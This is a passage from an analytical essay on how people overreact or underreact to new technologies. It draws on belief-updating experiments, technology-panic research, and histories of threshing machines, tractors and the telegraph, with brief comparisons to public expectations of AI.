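where strength is the natural logarithm of the odds. A card that justifies 90 per cent confidence then produces about 83 per cent, and one that justifies 55 per cent produces about 56.5 per cent. So the overreaction to a weak signal is large in proportion but small in absolute terms, and a single poor headline should do little damage. Many of them might do more, though we can't simply multiply the error by the number of headlines. When participants saw three cards at once, they gave them less weight than a single card that carried the same information.

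In another part of the experiment, participants could buy cards before guessing, and the mistake affected how many they bought. Most bought at least one card even when the cards were too weak to be worth the price. When the cards were strong and buying three was best, 81 per cent bought fewer. People who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking made smaller errors in both directions.

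This finding explains very little of the 30 per cent answer in the worked example. The noisy signal there is right 60 per cent of the time, which is near the switching point, so the formula above would raise the answer only from 3.0 to 3.1 per cent. Nearly all of the error must come from neglecting how rare change is. When Augenblick and colleagues varied the starting chance in a follow-up experiment, people neglected it only modestly. But the lowest starting chance they tried was 25 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show how badly people neglect a chance of 2 per cent or one in a thousand.

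Card games are artificial, so the same researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as an imaginary match went on. Fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets that took the lead in the fourth quarter, which are much stronger evidence.

Betting and financial markets show a similar pattern with real money at stake. Nobody knows the correct odds in a market, so Augenblick and colleagues used a mathematical result: if traders revise their beliefs correctly, prices should move, on average, only as much as uncertainty falls. They examined prices for about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and most news was weak. The excess disappeared or reversed close to the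 end, about two weeks before the contracts expired in the options market. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so they provide less direct evidence about belief than the cards do.

News about something that may happen years from now mostly provides weak signals, which are the kind people overrate. But this explanation for overreaction assumes that people pay attention to the news and know which outcome it makes more likely. They often don't know this when a technology is new. For example, a lawyer who reads that software can draft contracts may not know whether it will take away her work or bring her more clients.

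How people react to new information also depends on the question they are asked. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that people given the same information underreacted when judging the current state of the world but overreacted when revising their forecasts. This fits the difference between Massey and Wu's first study, where most people judged the bin and reacted too little, and their last, where they predicted the ball and reacted too much. It also suggests that a survey asking whether a technology has changed society could find complacency, while one asking what the technology will do next finds alarm or excitement. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024), whose model includes limits on attention, predicts overreaction in complex environments with noisy signals, conditions that describe most public argument about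 technology fairly well.

### When the worst case takes over

Balls and cards frighten nobody. Fear may add errors of its own, and writers on risk have described several.

In his 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier used the phrase to mean imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. This is narrower than overreaction to a feared change in general. He objected partly because people who think this way can justify either of two choices by considering only the dangers of the other. That spring, ash from an Icelandic volcano had grounded aircraft across Europe. Worst-case thinking could justify keeping them grounded because people might die in crashes, or letting them fly because people might die if organs for transplant didn't arrive.

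The objection to Schneier's criticism is that it works best when the worst case is known to be improbable. Emergency planners routinely consider the worst outcome they can reasonably expect, to find out whether a dam or a hospital could cope with it, without predicting that it will happen. When nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster, the claim that it's very unlikely also needs evidence. Planning for the worst case becomes worst-case thinking when planners stop asking how likely it is and what the preparations would cost.

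In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related failure that he called "probability neglect". When an outcome arouses strong emotion, he argued, people focus on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. One of his examples came from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Participants said they would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance of one. For a $20 loss of money, the corresponding answers were $1 and $18. The same rise in probability therefore increased the median payment eighteen-fold for the lost money but by less than half for the shock.

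Still, waiting for a possible shock is unpleasant in itself. Someone who pays $7 may be paying to avoid dread that would be almost as bad at a 1 per cent chance as at a 99 per cent chance. That makes the payment less foolish, but it would not justify a government spending as much on a remote danger as on a likely one. The sums were also hypothetical.

The economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein argued in 1999 that such errors can spread through a whole society. People tend to judge how common a danger is by how easily examples come to mind. In an "availability cascade", talk about a danger makes it easier to recall and so more believable, which produces more talk. Some people join in because they take other people's concern as evidence of danger, and others join because they don't want to seem callous. Activists and journalists can start the process deliberately.

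Their examples include Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported that it posed a cancer risk to children. Apple sales fell, and the manufacturer took Alar off the market for food crops. Kuran and Sunstein thought the public's fear went far beyond the evidence. But the US Environmental Protection Agency had itself classed a breakdown product of Alar as a probable human carcinogen, so the public had not invented the risk, and the dispute was over its size. A cascade explains how a belief spread but not whether it is true, so anyone who dismisses a widespread fear as a cascade still has to examine the evidence for it. The same process can also spread calm, as it may have done during the Beverly Hills Supper Club fire.

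### The cycle of technology panics

A technology panic is a period of widespread public worry about a new technology's effects, often on the young, that draws in politicians and researchers. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben argues that these panics repeat because of how the public, politicians and scientists depend on one another. She divides the cycle into four stages.

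Orben calls the first stage panic creation. A technology spreads quickly, takes up more of children's time, and people come to associate it with an existing social problem. Americans owned about 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Orben thinks such alarm rests on technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. Enthusiasts often share this belief. Some people predicted that the early Internet would create a level playing field for children, while others feared it would lead to their exploitation. Orben considers both views equally extreme.

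Politicians then take up the concern and ask scientists for answers, a stage she calls political outsourcing. This is an easy way for them to get attention, and it can distract the public from harder problems such as inequality. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for contributing to children's maladjustment, and Senator Estes Kefauver became well known by leading an investigation. Laws restricting comics followed, but adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games and music lyrics.

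In Orben's third stage, wheel reinvention, researchers treat each technology as if nothing like it had existed before. They usually begin by asking whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, and only later ask which children, which content and which direction the influence runs. Preston, for example, found that children who consumed more crime drama were more nervous and slept worse, but children who were already nervous may have been drawn to such dramas. By the time researchers have worked through these questions, public interest has moved on, and those who study the next technology start again with the same broad question. Orben finds nearly identical questions about addiction in research on radio, comics, television, video games and social media.

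In the last stage, the research has come too slowly to guide policy, and people begin to worry about a newer technology. Evidence may have little influence in the meantime, as happened with television. An American task force concluded that television violence was a major contributor to violence in society, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. Some critics argued that doctors should not play down television's effects merely because firm statistical proof was lacking.

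This last stage matters most for the argument from precedent. On Orben's account, evidence settled none of these worries. People stopped worrying about radio because they began worrying about television and its successors, not because anyone had shown radio to be harmless. She documents that research failed to accumulate, but does not claim that every worry was false. She warns that a seriously harmful technology may not exist yet but that someone will eventually invent one, and she wants researchers to be able to recognise it quickly.

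Her cases are limited evidence about overreaction in general. Like the clippings in Pessimists Archive, they leave out technologies that caused little alarm. Most also concern children's leisure, and a parent's worry about comics is a poor guide to how a weaver reacts to a loom. Some do look like overreaction given the evidence at the time, especially the confident claims about television. For others, the research was too weak to support either the alarm or the later amusement at it.

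Orben is also wary of a strong form of the precautionary principle, which would make a company prove that its product is harmless before selling it. She thinks this is extreme because it could hold back useful technologies and tends to ignore their benefits. Yet she accepts David Collingridge's 1980 point that by the time a technology's harms are plain, it may be so entrenched that controlling it is slow and expensive. She therefore favours technologies that are easy to correct, and policies that begin early and change as evidence comes in.

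Orben later made a stronger case for early action. According to the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell argued in the journal *Science* that technology companies, including those that sell AI, use the slow pace of research to resist regulation. They proposed a standard of "minimum viable evidence", which would let researchers and policymakers start testing remedies before they had proof of harm. The threshold would be even lower for a company that obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret.

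## Farm machinery: from threshing machines and steam ploughs to tractors

Farm machinery threatened adults' wages, so it is a better test than radio or comics of how people react when a machine can do their work. English labourers smashed hundreds of threshing machines in 1830. Steam ploughs and American tractors also replaced labour but met no comparable resistance.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

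Threshing separates grain from its husks. English farm labourers did it by hand until the late eighteenth century, beating the crop with a flail, and the work could supply up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and the machines spread quickly only after 1810. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth write in a policy brief that the machines could finish in weeks a job that had kept labourers busy for months (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2019).

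Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities, many of them in the name of a mythical leader, Captain Swing. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army eventually suppressed the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which were never carried out.

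Labourers had other grievances besides the machines. The harvest had been poor, and landowners had been enclosing the commons where labourers kept their animals. News had also arrived of revolution in France and Belgium. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) examines how much the machines mattered. Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually because a farm for sale or lease had one. They added machines recorded in official farming surveys and compared the results with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 per cent of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of those with one.

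That comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers who expected trouble avoided buying them, or overstate it if some other feature of a parish attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that influenced where the machines went but did not otherwise affect unrest, and chose the soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes that were all clay had about half as many machines and half as many riots as parishes with no clay. Before 1830, the two kinds of parish had been about equally peaceful.

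By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, which is hard to take literally when the average parish had 0.3. Missing records probably explain much of why the estimate is so high. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement mentioning one. If about one machine in nine was advertised everywhere, each actual machine would have led to closer to 0.7 more riots, which is still a large effect. The method also assumes that soil affected unrest only through the machines. Wheat districts may have differed in other ways, such as in how many labourers they laid off each winter. Caprettini and Voth found no difference in population density, occupations, poor relief or earlier unrest, though the records of earlier unrest are sparse.

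Labourers with other ways to earn a living rioted less. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in more distant ones. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because they could not apply the soil method to these smaller groups of parishes. They also contrast threshing with the later displacement of telephone operators, which was more gradual and affected a much smaller part of the workforce.

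The rioters were right that threshing machines threatened their work. In 1834 winter unemployment was modestly higher where the machines had spread, at 7.6 per cent compared with 5.5 per cent elsewhere, while summer unemployment was no different.

The riots may also have slowed innovation. An earlier version of the study, a discussion paper also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. Caprettini and Voth left this claim out of the published abstract, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

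### The Luddites and Engels' pause

The Luddites of the 1810s had a similar grievance but numbered a few thousand, whereas farm labourers were the largest group of workers in most English counties. Transformer's explanation of why the Luddites lost therefore does not fit the Swing rioters well, because they could not keep the machines out for good despite their numbers.

Both groups lived through Engels' pause, which the economic historian Robert Allen named after Friedrich Engels's account of the English working class in 1844. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years the real wage grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

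Allen's explanation is that new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Their share of national income rose from 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of their profits in more machinery and buildings. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to rise in line with productivity.

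Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. Using newer estimates of national output, Crafts finds that output per worker rose by only about 16 per cent between 1770 and 1820, while workers' real earnings rose by about 12 per cent. The gap widened after 1820 but had nearly closed again by 1850. On these figures, workers did not miss out on a boom, because output per worker also grew slowly.

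The dispute over labour's share of national income comes partly from how each historian adjusts wages for inflation. Dividing wages by the cost of living shows whether workers could buy more, but measuring how income was split between workers and owners requires dividing by the price of everything the country produced. The two measures moved differently because Britain made a lot of cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper, while workers spent much of their money on other things. Allen had no good annual series for output prices, so he used the cost of living for both. He estimates that labour's share fell from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860. Crafts, using a newer series for output prices, estimates that it rose to 60 per cent.

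A third economic historian, Gregory Clark, thinks wages grew much faster than either Allen or Crafts estimates, but neither of them finds his wage series convincing. Allen and Crafts disagree about whether owners took a larger share of income, but agree that the average worker's standard of living improved very slowly. Crafts thinks even this was a good result, because in earlier periods such fast population growth would have lowered wages. The average could rise slightly even if hand-threshers or croppers were ruined.

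Crafts concludes that economists must look elsewhere for a historical example of rapid automation sharply reducing labour's share of income, and he has in mind the use of Engels' pause in debates about AI. But if productivity grew slowly throughout the industrial revolution, the period is also poor evidence that workers come through rapid automation unharmed.

### Iron ploughs and steam ploughs

Ploughs drew less violence than threshing machines, probably because threshing by hand occupied many men for months when there was little other work, whereas a better horse-drawn plough still needed a ploughman and his team. But a plough also saves labour compared with a spade, and farmers knew it. Caprettini and Voth cite a Victorian report of an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many labourers "thrown upon him" that he gave up the plough and had them dig.

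According to a popular story, American farmers around 1800 refused iron ploughs because they thought iron poisoned the soil and made weeds grow. The story is usually about Charles Newbold of New Jersey, who patented a cast-iron plough in 1797 and struggled to sell it. The patent is well documented, but retellings rarely name a farmer who thought iron poisoned the soil or quote a letter or newspaper from the time, and they don't indicate how many people shared the belief.

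Newbold also cast his plough's working parts in one piece, so a farmer who broke the tip on a stone had to replace all of them. Jethro Wood of New York patented a plough with replaceable parts in 1819, and iron ploughs then became popular. Some farmers may have worried about their soil, but the cost of repairs explains the poor sales at least as well.

Steam reached English fields in the 1850s. Steam engines were heavy enough to sink into wet ground or pack the soil down, so engineers kept them at the edge of the field and pulled the plough by cable. John Fowler won a £500 prize from the Royal Agricultural Society in 1858 for such a system. In the version that became standard, two engines stood on opposite sides of the field. One dragged the plough across by winding in a wire cable on a drum beneath its boiler. The plough was like a seesaw, with a set of blades facing each way, so at the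 far side the crew tipped it over and the other engine pulled it back. Both engines then moved forward to start the next strip.

Two engines and their tackle cost far more than a team of horses, and they suited large, level fields. Some big landowners bought their own, but many farmers hired a contractor who travelled from farm to farm. Agricultural societies promoted steam ploughing with prizes and trials. Ordinary farmers were more cautious, and most kept their horses, which they still needed for carting and lighter work.

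Steam ploughs did not set off a wave of machine-breaking. By then farm labourers had more chance of finding work in towns or overseas, and the ploughs, unlike threshing machines, did not take away their winter income. But the labourers left little testimony of their own, and the surviving accounts come mostly from landowners, engineers and farming journals, so the absence of riots does not show that ploughmen welcomed the new machines.

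### The tractor's slow victory

The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, traced how the tractor replaced the horse on American farms between 1910 and 1960. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960, when there were over 4.5 million tractors. How slow this looks depends on the measure:

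| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

In 1940 fewer than a quarter of farms had a tractor, yet tractors already supplied about two-thirds of the power available for pulling. This was possible because larger farms bought them first and one tractor could do the work of several animals. Spending on new equipment shifted even earlier, and by the mid-1920s horses made up only 15 to 30 per cent of new power capacity in most years.

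Many farms used both tractors and horses. Tractors in 1920 could plough and harrow, but they could not work between rows of growing crops without crushing them, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. International Harvester's Farmall, introduced in 1924, was the first tractor that could do both jobs. Allis-Chalmers fitted rubber tyres to its new models in 1932, which made tractors useful for hauling, and within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, argues that tractors spread rapidly wherever they were useful, and spread to other uses only after manufacturers made them more versatile. If so, a low overall adoption rate may conceal quick adoption in a few uses.

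Economists had long regarded the overall pace of tractor adoption as too slow. Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not. Such estimates usually compare the cost of ploughing a given farm by tractor and by horse. Olmstead and Rhode object that farmers changed their farms to suit the tractor. In North and South Dakota, 44 per cent of early buyers took on more land, an average of 139 acres each. Others ploughed their neighbours' fields for a fee.

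Olmstead and Rhode also point out that the tractor made horses cheaper. Horse and hay prices fell as northern farmers and city businesses got rid of their animals. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market. In 1925 only 1.3 per cent of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor, but horses there already cost half as much as in 1920, so southern farmers who stayed with horses could get them cheaply.

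Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, agree that the farmers were sensible but give a different reason. Horses needed more labour than tractors, in the field and in the stable, so the saving from a tractor depended on wages. Real farm wages barely moved from 1910 to 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractor sales took off. The quality of the average new tractor also more than doubled between 1920 and 1955.

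To test this, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model of farmers who always choose the cheapest method and face no obstacles such as a shortage of credit. The model closely matched the actual spread of the tractor. When they held wages at the 1910 level, it predicted about 30 per cent too few tractors by the late 1950s, and when they held tractor quality constant, it predicted far too few. Holding horse prices constant made almost no difference, because the animal itself was a small part of the cost of using horses. This only partly contradicts Olmstead and Rhode, because their argument also covers the price of feed and is strongest for the South.

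The model's good fit is less impressive for 1910 and 1960, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its settings to match the figures for those years. They also adjusted farm productivity each year so that the model's total output matched actual output. And in the model, horses disappear faster after 1940 than they really did. Olmstead and Rhode think affection was part of the reason, since many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor. The model leaves out stubbornness, so it can't prove that no farmers were stubborn, but it does show that most of the delay can be explained without it. On this evidence, a farmer who kept his horses in 1920 was making a financial calculation rather than displaying normalcy bias.

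Horse breeders reacted quickly. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds within ten years. Officials at the US Department of Agriculture expected a shortage and published articles with titles such as "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight". In 1931 they were still warning that farmers were raising only half the foals needed to maintain the stock. Olmstead and Rhode think the breeders had seen that the age of the horse was ending. But the breeders may only have noticed that a grown horse now sold for less than it cost to raise, which would have been reason enough to breed fewer, without any forecast about tractors.

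### The campaign for the horse

The tractor had organised opponents. The Horse Association of America, founded in 1919, represented breeders and others who made their living from horses. It told farmers that they could raise their own horses and grow their own feed, while a tractor made them dependent on machinery makers and oil companies. The association blamed this dependence for many of the farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s.

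Olmstead and Rhode find the complaint exaggerated. In 1955 tractors accounted for only about 6 per cent of what farmers spent on production and living expenses, and they made farmers less dependent on hired men. But a figure from 1955 is weak evidence about a farmer who had borrowed to buy a tractor just before crop prices collapsed in the early 1920s. Opponents of the tractor were right that it would disrupt the crop market. American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and of 65 million in 1930. Olmstead and Rhode think the land freed from feeding them almost certainly depressed farm prices and contributed to the upheavals of the interwar years.

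Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy at Harvard, wrote about the fight over the tractor in his 2016 book *Innovation and Its Enemies*. He argued that people resist a new technology mainly because they expect to lose something, such as income, status or a way of life, and much less because it is new. Established industries often lead the resistance and present their own losses as dangers to the public. The Horse Association fits this pattern well, since its members had money at stake and campaigned in the name of the independent farmer.

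Juma's account is more useful for predicting who will object than for judging whether they are right. The threshing labourers and the Horse Association both had something to lose, and both were partly correct about what would happen. The account also doesn't explain why the labourers burned ricks while the association printed pamphlets. This must be partly because the horse breeders had capital, access to politicians and other lines of business, and few of the labourers had any of these.

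Farm workers had the most to lose from the tractor. Olmstead and Rhode cautiously estimate that by 1960 it had removed the need for about 1.7 million of them, which was 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. It had also caused at least 956,000 farms to disappear. Much of this displacement took place in the 1940s and 1950s, when wages were rising and there was work in the cities. The lack of violence fits Caprettini and Voth's finding that machines cause less unrest where people can find other jobs.

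### Are workers like horses?

In 1983 the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its central place in production just as horses had lost theirs in farming to the tractor, gradually at first and then entirely.

The comparison between horses and workers is about cost. An employer will use a horse or hire a worker only if the work is worth more than the upkeep. When a rival machine improves, horses can stay competitive for a time if their price falls. Their price did fall, and by 1925 a grown horse cost less than half what it had in 1915, after adjusting for inflation. But however cheap horses became, farmers still had to pay for their feed and care. Once tractors could do every job on the farm for less than that, hardly any farmer needed horses. Leontief feared that wages could likewise fall until they no longer supported a worker, and that some machines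 would still be cheaper.

Few farm horses went straight from the plough to the slaughterhouse. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only about 6 per cent died in federally inspected meat plants. The population shrank mainly because breeders produced fewer foals, and the average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. Breeders could respond to lower demand in this way, but employers do not decide how many people are born, so workers still need an income when demand for their labour falls.

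The usual reply to Leontief is that people can do things horses cannot. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT argued in 2015 that people can own capital and vote, and others add that people can retrain.

A farmer who owned his land and his tractor gained from the machine, while his hired man did not. In Allen's account of Engels' pause, the gains from new technology went to the owners of capital for decades, and most workers owned very little capital.

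The right to vote may protect workers better, and hardly any of the Swing rioters had it. Voth told the American Economic Association that displaced workers need a welfare system that lets society adopt the technology without making them lose too much. Workers who can vote can demand such a system, which horses never could. But voting helps displaced workers only if there are enough of them, or if enough other people take their side.

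Retraining has the best record of the three. According to Manuelli and Seshadri, the number of American farm workers fell from 11.7 million in 1910 to 6.0 million in 1960. Most of those who left could do other work, unlike plough horses. Retraining worked because the tractor replaced people in one industry while others were hiring. It is an answer to Leontief only as long as there is other work that people do better or more cheaply than machines, and people disagree about whether AI will leave enough of it.

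## The telegraph and the telephone

The telegraph and the telephone let people do something new, unlike threshing machines and tractors, which farmers bought to do familiar work with fewer workers. Many of the first reactions to the telegraph and the telephone were hopeful. The telephone system later eliminated jobs too, when dials replaced most of the women who connected calls by hand.

### The cable that worked for three weeks

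Telegraph companies were sending messages overland by the 1840s, but news still had to cross the Atlantic by ship. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, raised money for an undersea cable, and the first attempt, in 1857, ended when the cable broke. In 1858 two ships met in mid-ocean, joined their halves of a cable and sailed in opposite directions. It broke three more times, and the crews repaired it each time. On 5 August Field reported from Newfoundland that the whole cable lay intact on the seabed, according to American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred and Twenty Five Years Ago*.

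On 16 August Queen Victoria sent President Buchanan a 98-word message. It took sixteen and a half hours to get through, about ten minutes a word, which still seemed miraculous to people used to waiting for a ship. New Yorkers celebrated two days later, and the city set 1 September for an official jubilee, according to *1858 Atlantic Cable New York Celebration*. Atlas Obscura's *New York Once Threw a Giant Parade to Celebrate a 1,600-Mile Cable* quotes a newspaper correspondent who thought the procession up Broadway surpassed any public display the country had seen.

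Many people expected the Atlantic cable to prevent wars. Scientific American's *The Atlantic Cable Laid* called it "a bond of peace between the nations". Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick, in a book published that year and excerpted in The Globalist, said old hostilities could not survive once all nations could exchange thoughts by telegraph. The London *Times*, quoted in *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph* by Cyrus's brother Henry Field, said nothing since Columbus's discovery was comparable.

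The line went dead on 1 September, the day of the jubilee, after carrying 732 messages. In late August the British government had used it to cancel orders for two regiments to sail home from Canada, which saved about £50,000. Even so, some people now called Field a fraud, and the *Boston Courier* asked whether the cable had been a humbug. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) reports that the public had little confidence left after another cable broke in 1865, and that the success of the next one in July 1866 came as a surprise.

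Within eight years, public opinion overreacted in one direction and then in the other. The Queen's message showed that engineers could send a signal across an ocean, but it was weak evidence that the cable would last and almost no evidence about war. The failure showed that this cable was defective, but it didn't show that the idea was hopeless.

The experts had disagreed from the start. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had worked out that signals blur as they travel through an undersea cable, and that for a given design

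delay per signal ∝ (length of cable)²

so a cable ten times as long would be a hundred times as slow. Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who had taken up electrical research and became the company's electrician, rejected this on the strength of his own experiments. He tried to force signals through with about 2,000 volts, which probably hastened the cable's end. Thomson was right about the physics, but he had also backed the venture. A spectator on Broadway could hardly have known which of them to believe.

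The telegraph did not bring the hoped-for end to war. *Rare Opportunity or History Revisited?* (Anderson, 2023), which compares public expectations of the telegraph with those of AI, lists the wars that followed, from the American Civil War to the First World War. Nobody can say how many wars there would have been without the telegraph. Britain and the United States did stay at peace, but they had been at peace since 1815, before a telegraph cable connected them.

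Fast messages may have made some crises worse. In 1861 an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail ship, the *Trent*. No transatlantic cable was working, so exchanging letters took weeks, and people had time to calm down. In 1870 the Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, shortened a telegram from Ems so that it read like an insult to France, and gave it to the press. France declared war within a week.

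### Fast news, tired nerves and monopoly

Some people were skeptical of the telegraph. A writer in the *New York Times* complained in 1858 that telegraphic news was "too fast for the truth", and asked why anyone wanted scraps of it when the mail took only ten days. Henry David Thoreau had already suggested in *Walden* (1854) that people in Maine and Texas might have nothing important to say to each other.

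The best-known medical warning came from George Beard, a New York neurologist who popularised the diagnosis of neurasthenia, or nervous exhaustion. In *American Nervousness* (1881) he blamed Americans' nervous exhaustion on five features of modern civilisation: steam power, the periodical press, the telegraph, the sciences and the mental activity of women. He argued that merchants had once learned of price changes slowly, by ship, but now heard of every change at once and could never rest. He based this on his patients and on general observation, and did not compare merchants who used the telegraph with similar merchants who did not. Doctors later largely abandoned his diagnosis.

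Other critics worried about who would own the telegraph. Alfred Vail, who worked on it with Samuel Morse, expected it to do more good than any earlier discovery if it was properly guided, and enormous evil in the wrong hands. The politician Henry Clay saw early on that whoever controlled the telegraph might control information. Anderson shows that the fear of monopoly came true in the United States, where Western Union took over most of the business within a few decades and successfully lobbied against nationalisation. In Britain, the same complaint led the government to buy out the telegraph companies.

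The telegraph also brought harms that attracted less attention. Western Union employed so many messenger boys that the geographer Gregory Downey calls them the country's largest child-labour army. The poles and wires were dangerous too. In Georgia Tech's *Fears, Promises, and Emerging Tech*, the historian Gloria Calhoun writes that overhead wires in Montreal kept firefighters from reaching burning buildings. City leaders discussed burying the wires for 30 years, and acted only when fire insurers threatened to stop covering the city centre.

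Worries about morals proved less accurate. Some people feared that operators would conduct illicit romances over the wires. Marriages by telegraph were popular but drew public disapproval. Anderson finds that the main practical result was a new kind of romantic novel.

### What the cable did to the cotton trade

The successful cable of 1866 makes it possible to measure one of the telegraph's effects. Cotton made up more than half of American exports and a third of British imports. Merchants bought it in New York and shipped it to Liverpool without knowing what it would sell for when it arrived. Their latest news from Liverpool was usually about ten days old until 28 July 1866, and about a day old afterwards. Weather and technical failures determined when the cable opened, so merchants could not have planned around the date.

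Steinwender collected daily prices for the same grade of cotton in both cities from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury*, along with shipments, freight costs and the dates when news arrived. Her data cover 604 working days, from one year before the opening to one year after.

In 1865, late news led New Yorkers to sell cotton too cheaply and ship too little of it for more than a week. On 30 September, demand rose in Liverpool, and merchants there discovered that they had overestimated the stock of cotton. The price jumped from 21.5 to 24 pence a pound within two days. The next steamship to reach New York, on 2 October, carried Liverpool prices from 23 September. New Yorkers heard about the jump only on 9 October, when their own price rose and exports picked up.

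| | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest news from Liverpool, in working days | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Average price gap between the cities, in pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Variance of the price gap | 3.36 | 0.25 |
| Average daily exports to Liverpool, in bales | 460 | 632 |

The average gap fell by 35 per cent, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93 per cent. Exports rose by 37 per cent on average and became more variable, because merchants could adjust their shipments to demand.

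The American Civil War had ended only three months before the first of these years, so the trade might have been settling down anyway. Steinwender answers that harvests were similar in the two years and that changes in freight costs do not explain the result. She also checked whether merchants were responding to the news itself. Before the cable, New York prices followed the Liverpool price brought by the last ship and did not respond to the previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York could have known.

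She also compared days when bad weather delayed the ships with days when they arrived promptly, and days when the cable worked with days when it did not. Each extra day of delay was associated with about 23 per cent more variance in the gap. This estimate falls to 15 per cent when she controls for the telegraph's arrival, and is then too imprecise to rule out zero with much confidence. The sudden change in July 1866 is therefore better evidence than the day-to-day variation.

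Steinwender estimates the efficiency gain at 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters came from better timing of shipments within the year and the rest from the higher volume. The gain is large, but it applies to one commodity, which she chose because newspapers covered it so closely. Two days after the cable opened, the *New York Evening Post* predicted that the cable would tend to equalise prices and remove uncertainty from trade, which proved correct for cotton.

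These figures also bear on the complaint that telegraphic news was too fast to be true. Before the cable, a 10 per cent rise in the latest known Liverpool price raised the New York price by about 4 per cent, and afterwards by about 7 per cent. Merchants evidently trusted a fresh price more than an old one. But prices are easier to check than rumours of a battle or of an insult to an ambassador. Beard's merchants had fewer nasty surprises after 1866 but more decisions to make, and trade statistics don't measure how anxious they were.

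### Comparing the telegraph with AI

Anderson finds that people hoped both technologies would benefit the economy and serve the public good, and that they worried about monopoly, regulation and control in both cases. Taking the telegraph as a guide, he concludes that emphasising positive expectations of AI is more likely to produce definite results than prohibitions are.

For the telegraph, he drew on histories and on books and articles of the period. For AI, he used opinion surveys and popular literature, and he searched 562 pages of 2019 public comments on the European Commission's draft guidelines for trustworthy AI. He counted a word once per comment, and only if it expressed a concern or a hope. Bias came up in 98 comments, insufficient regulation in 62, democracy in 45 and job losses in 23. The most common hope, for economic benefits, came up in 17.

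This method can show that the same themes occurred in both periods, but not that they were equally common. Anderson has no counts for the telegraph, and his examples come from people who had something memorable to say about it. The comments on AI came from businesses, unions, churches, law associations and private individuals who had all chosen to respond to a document about ethics, so they are not a representative sample of the public either.

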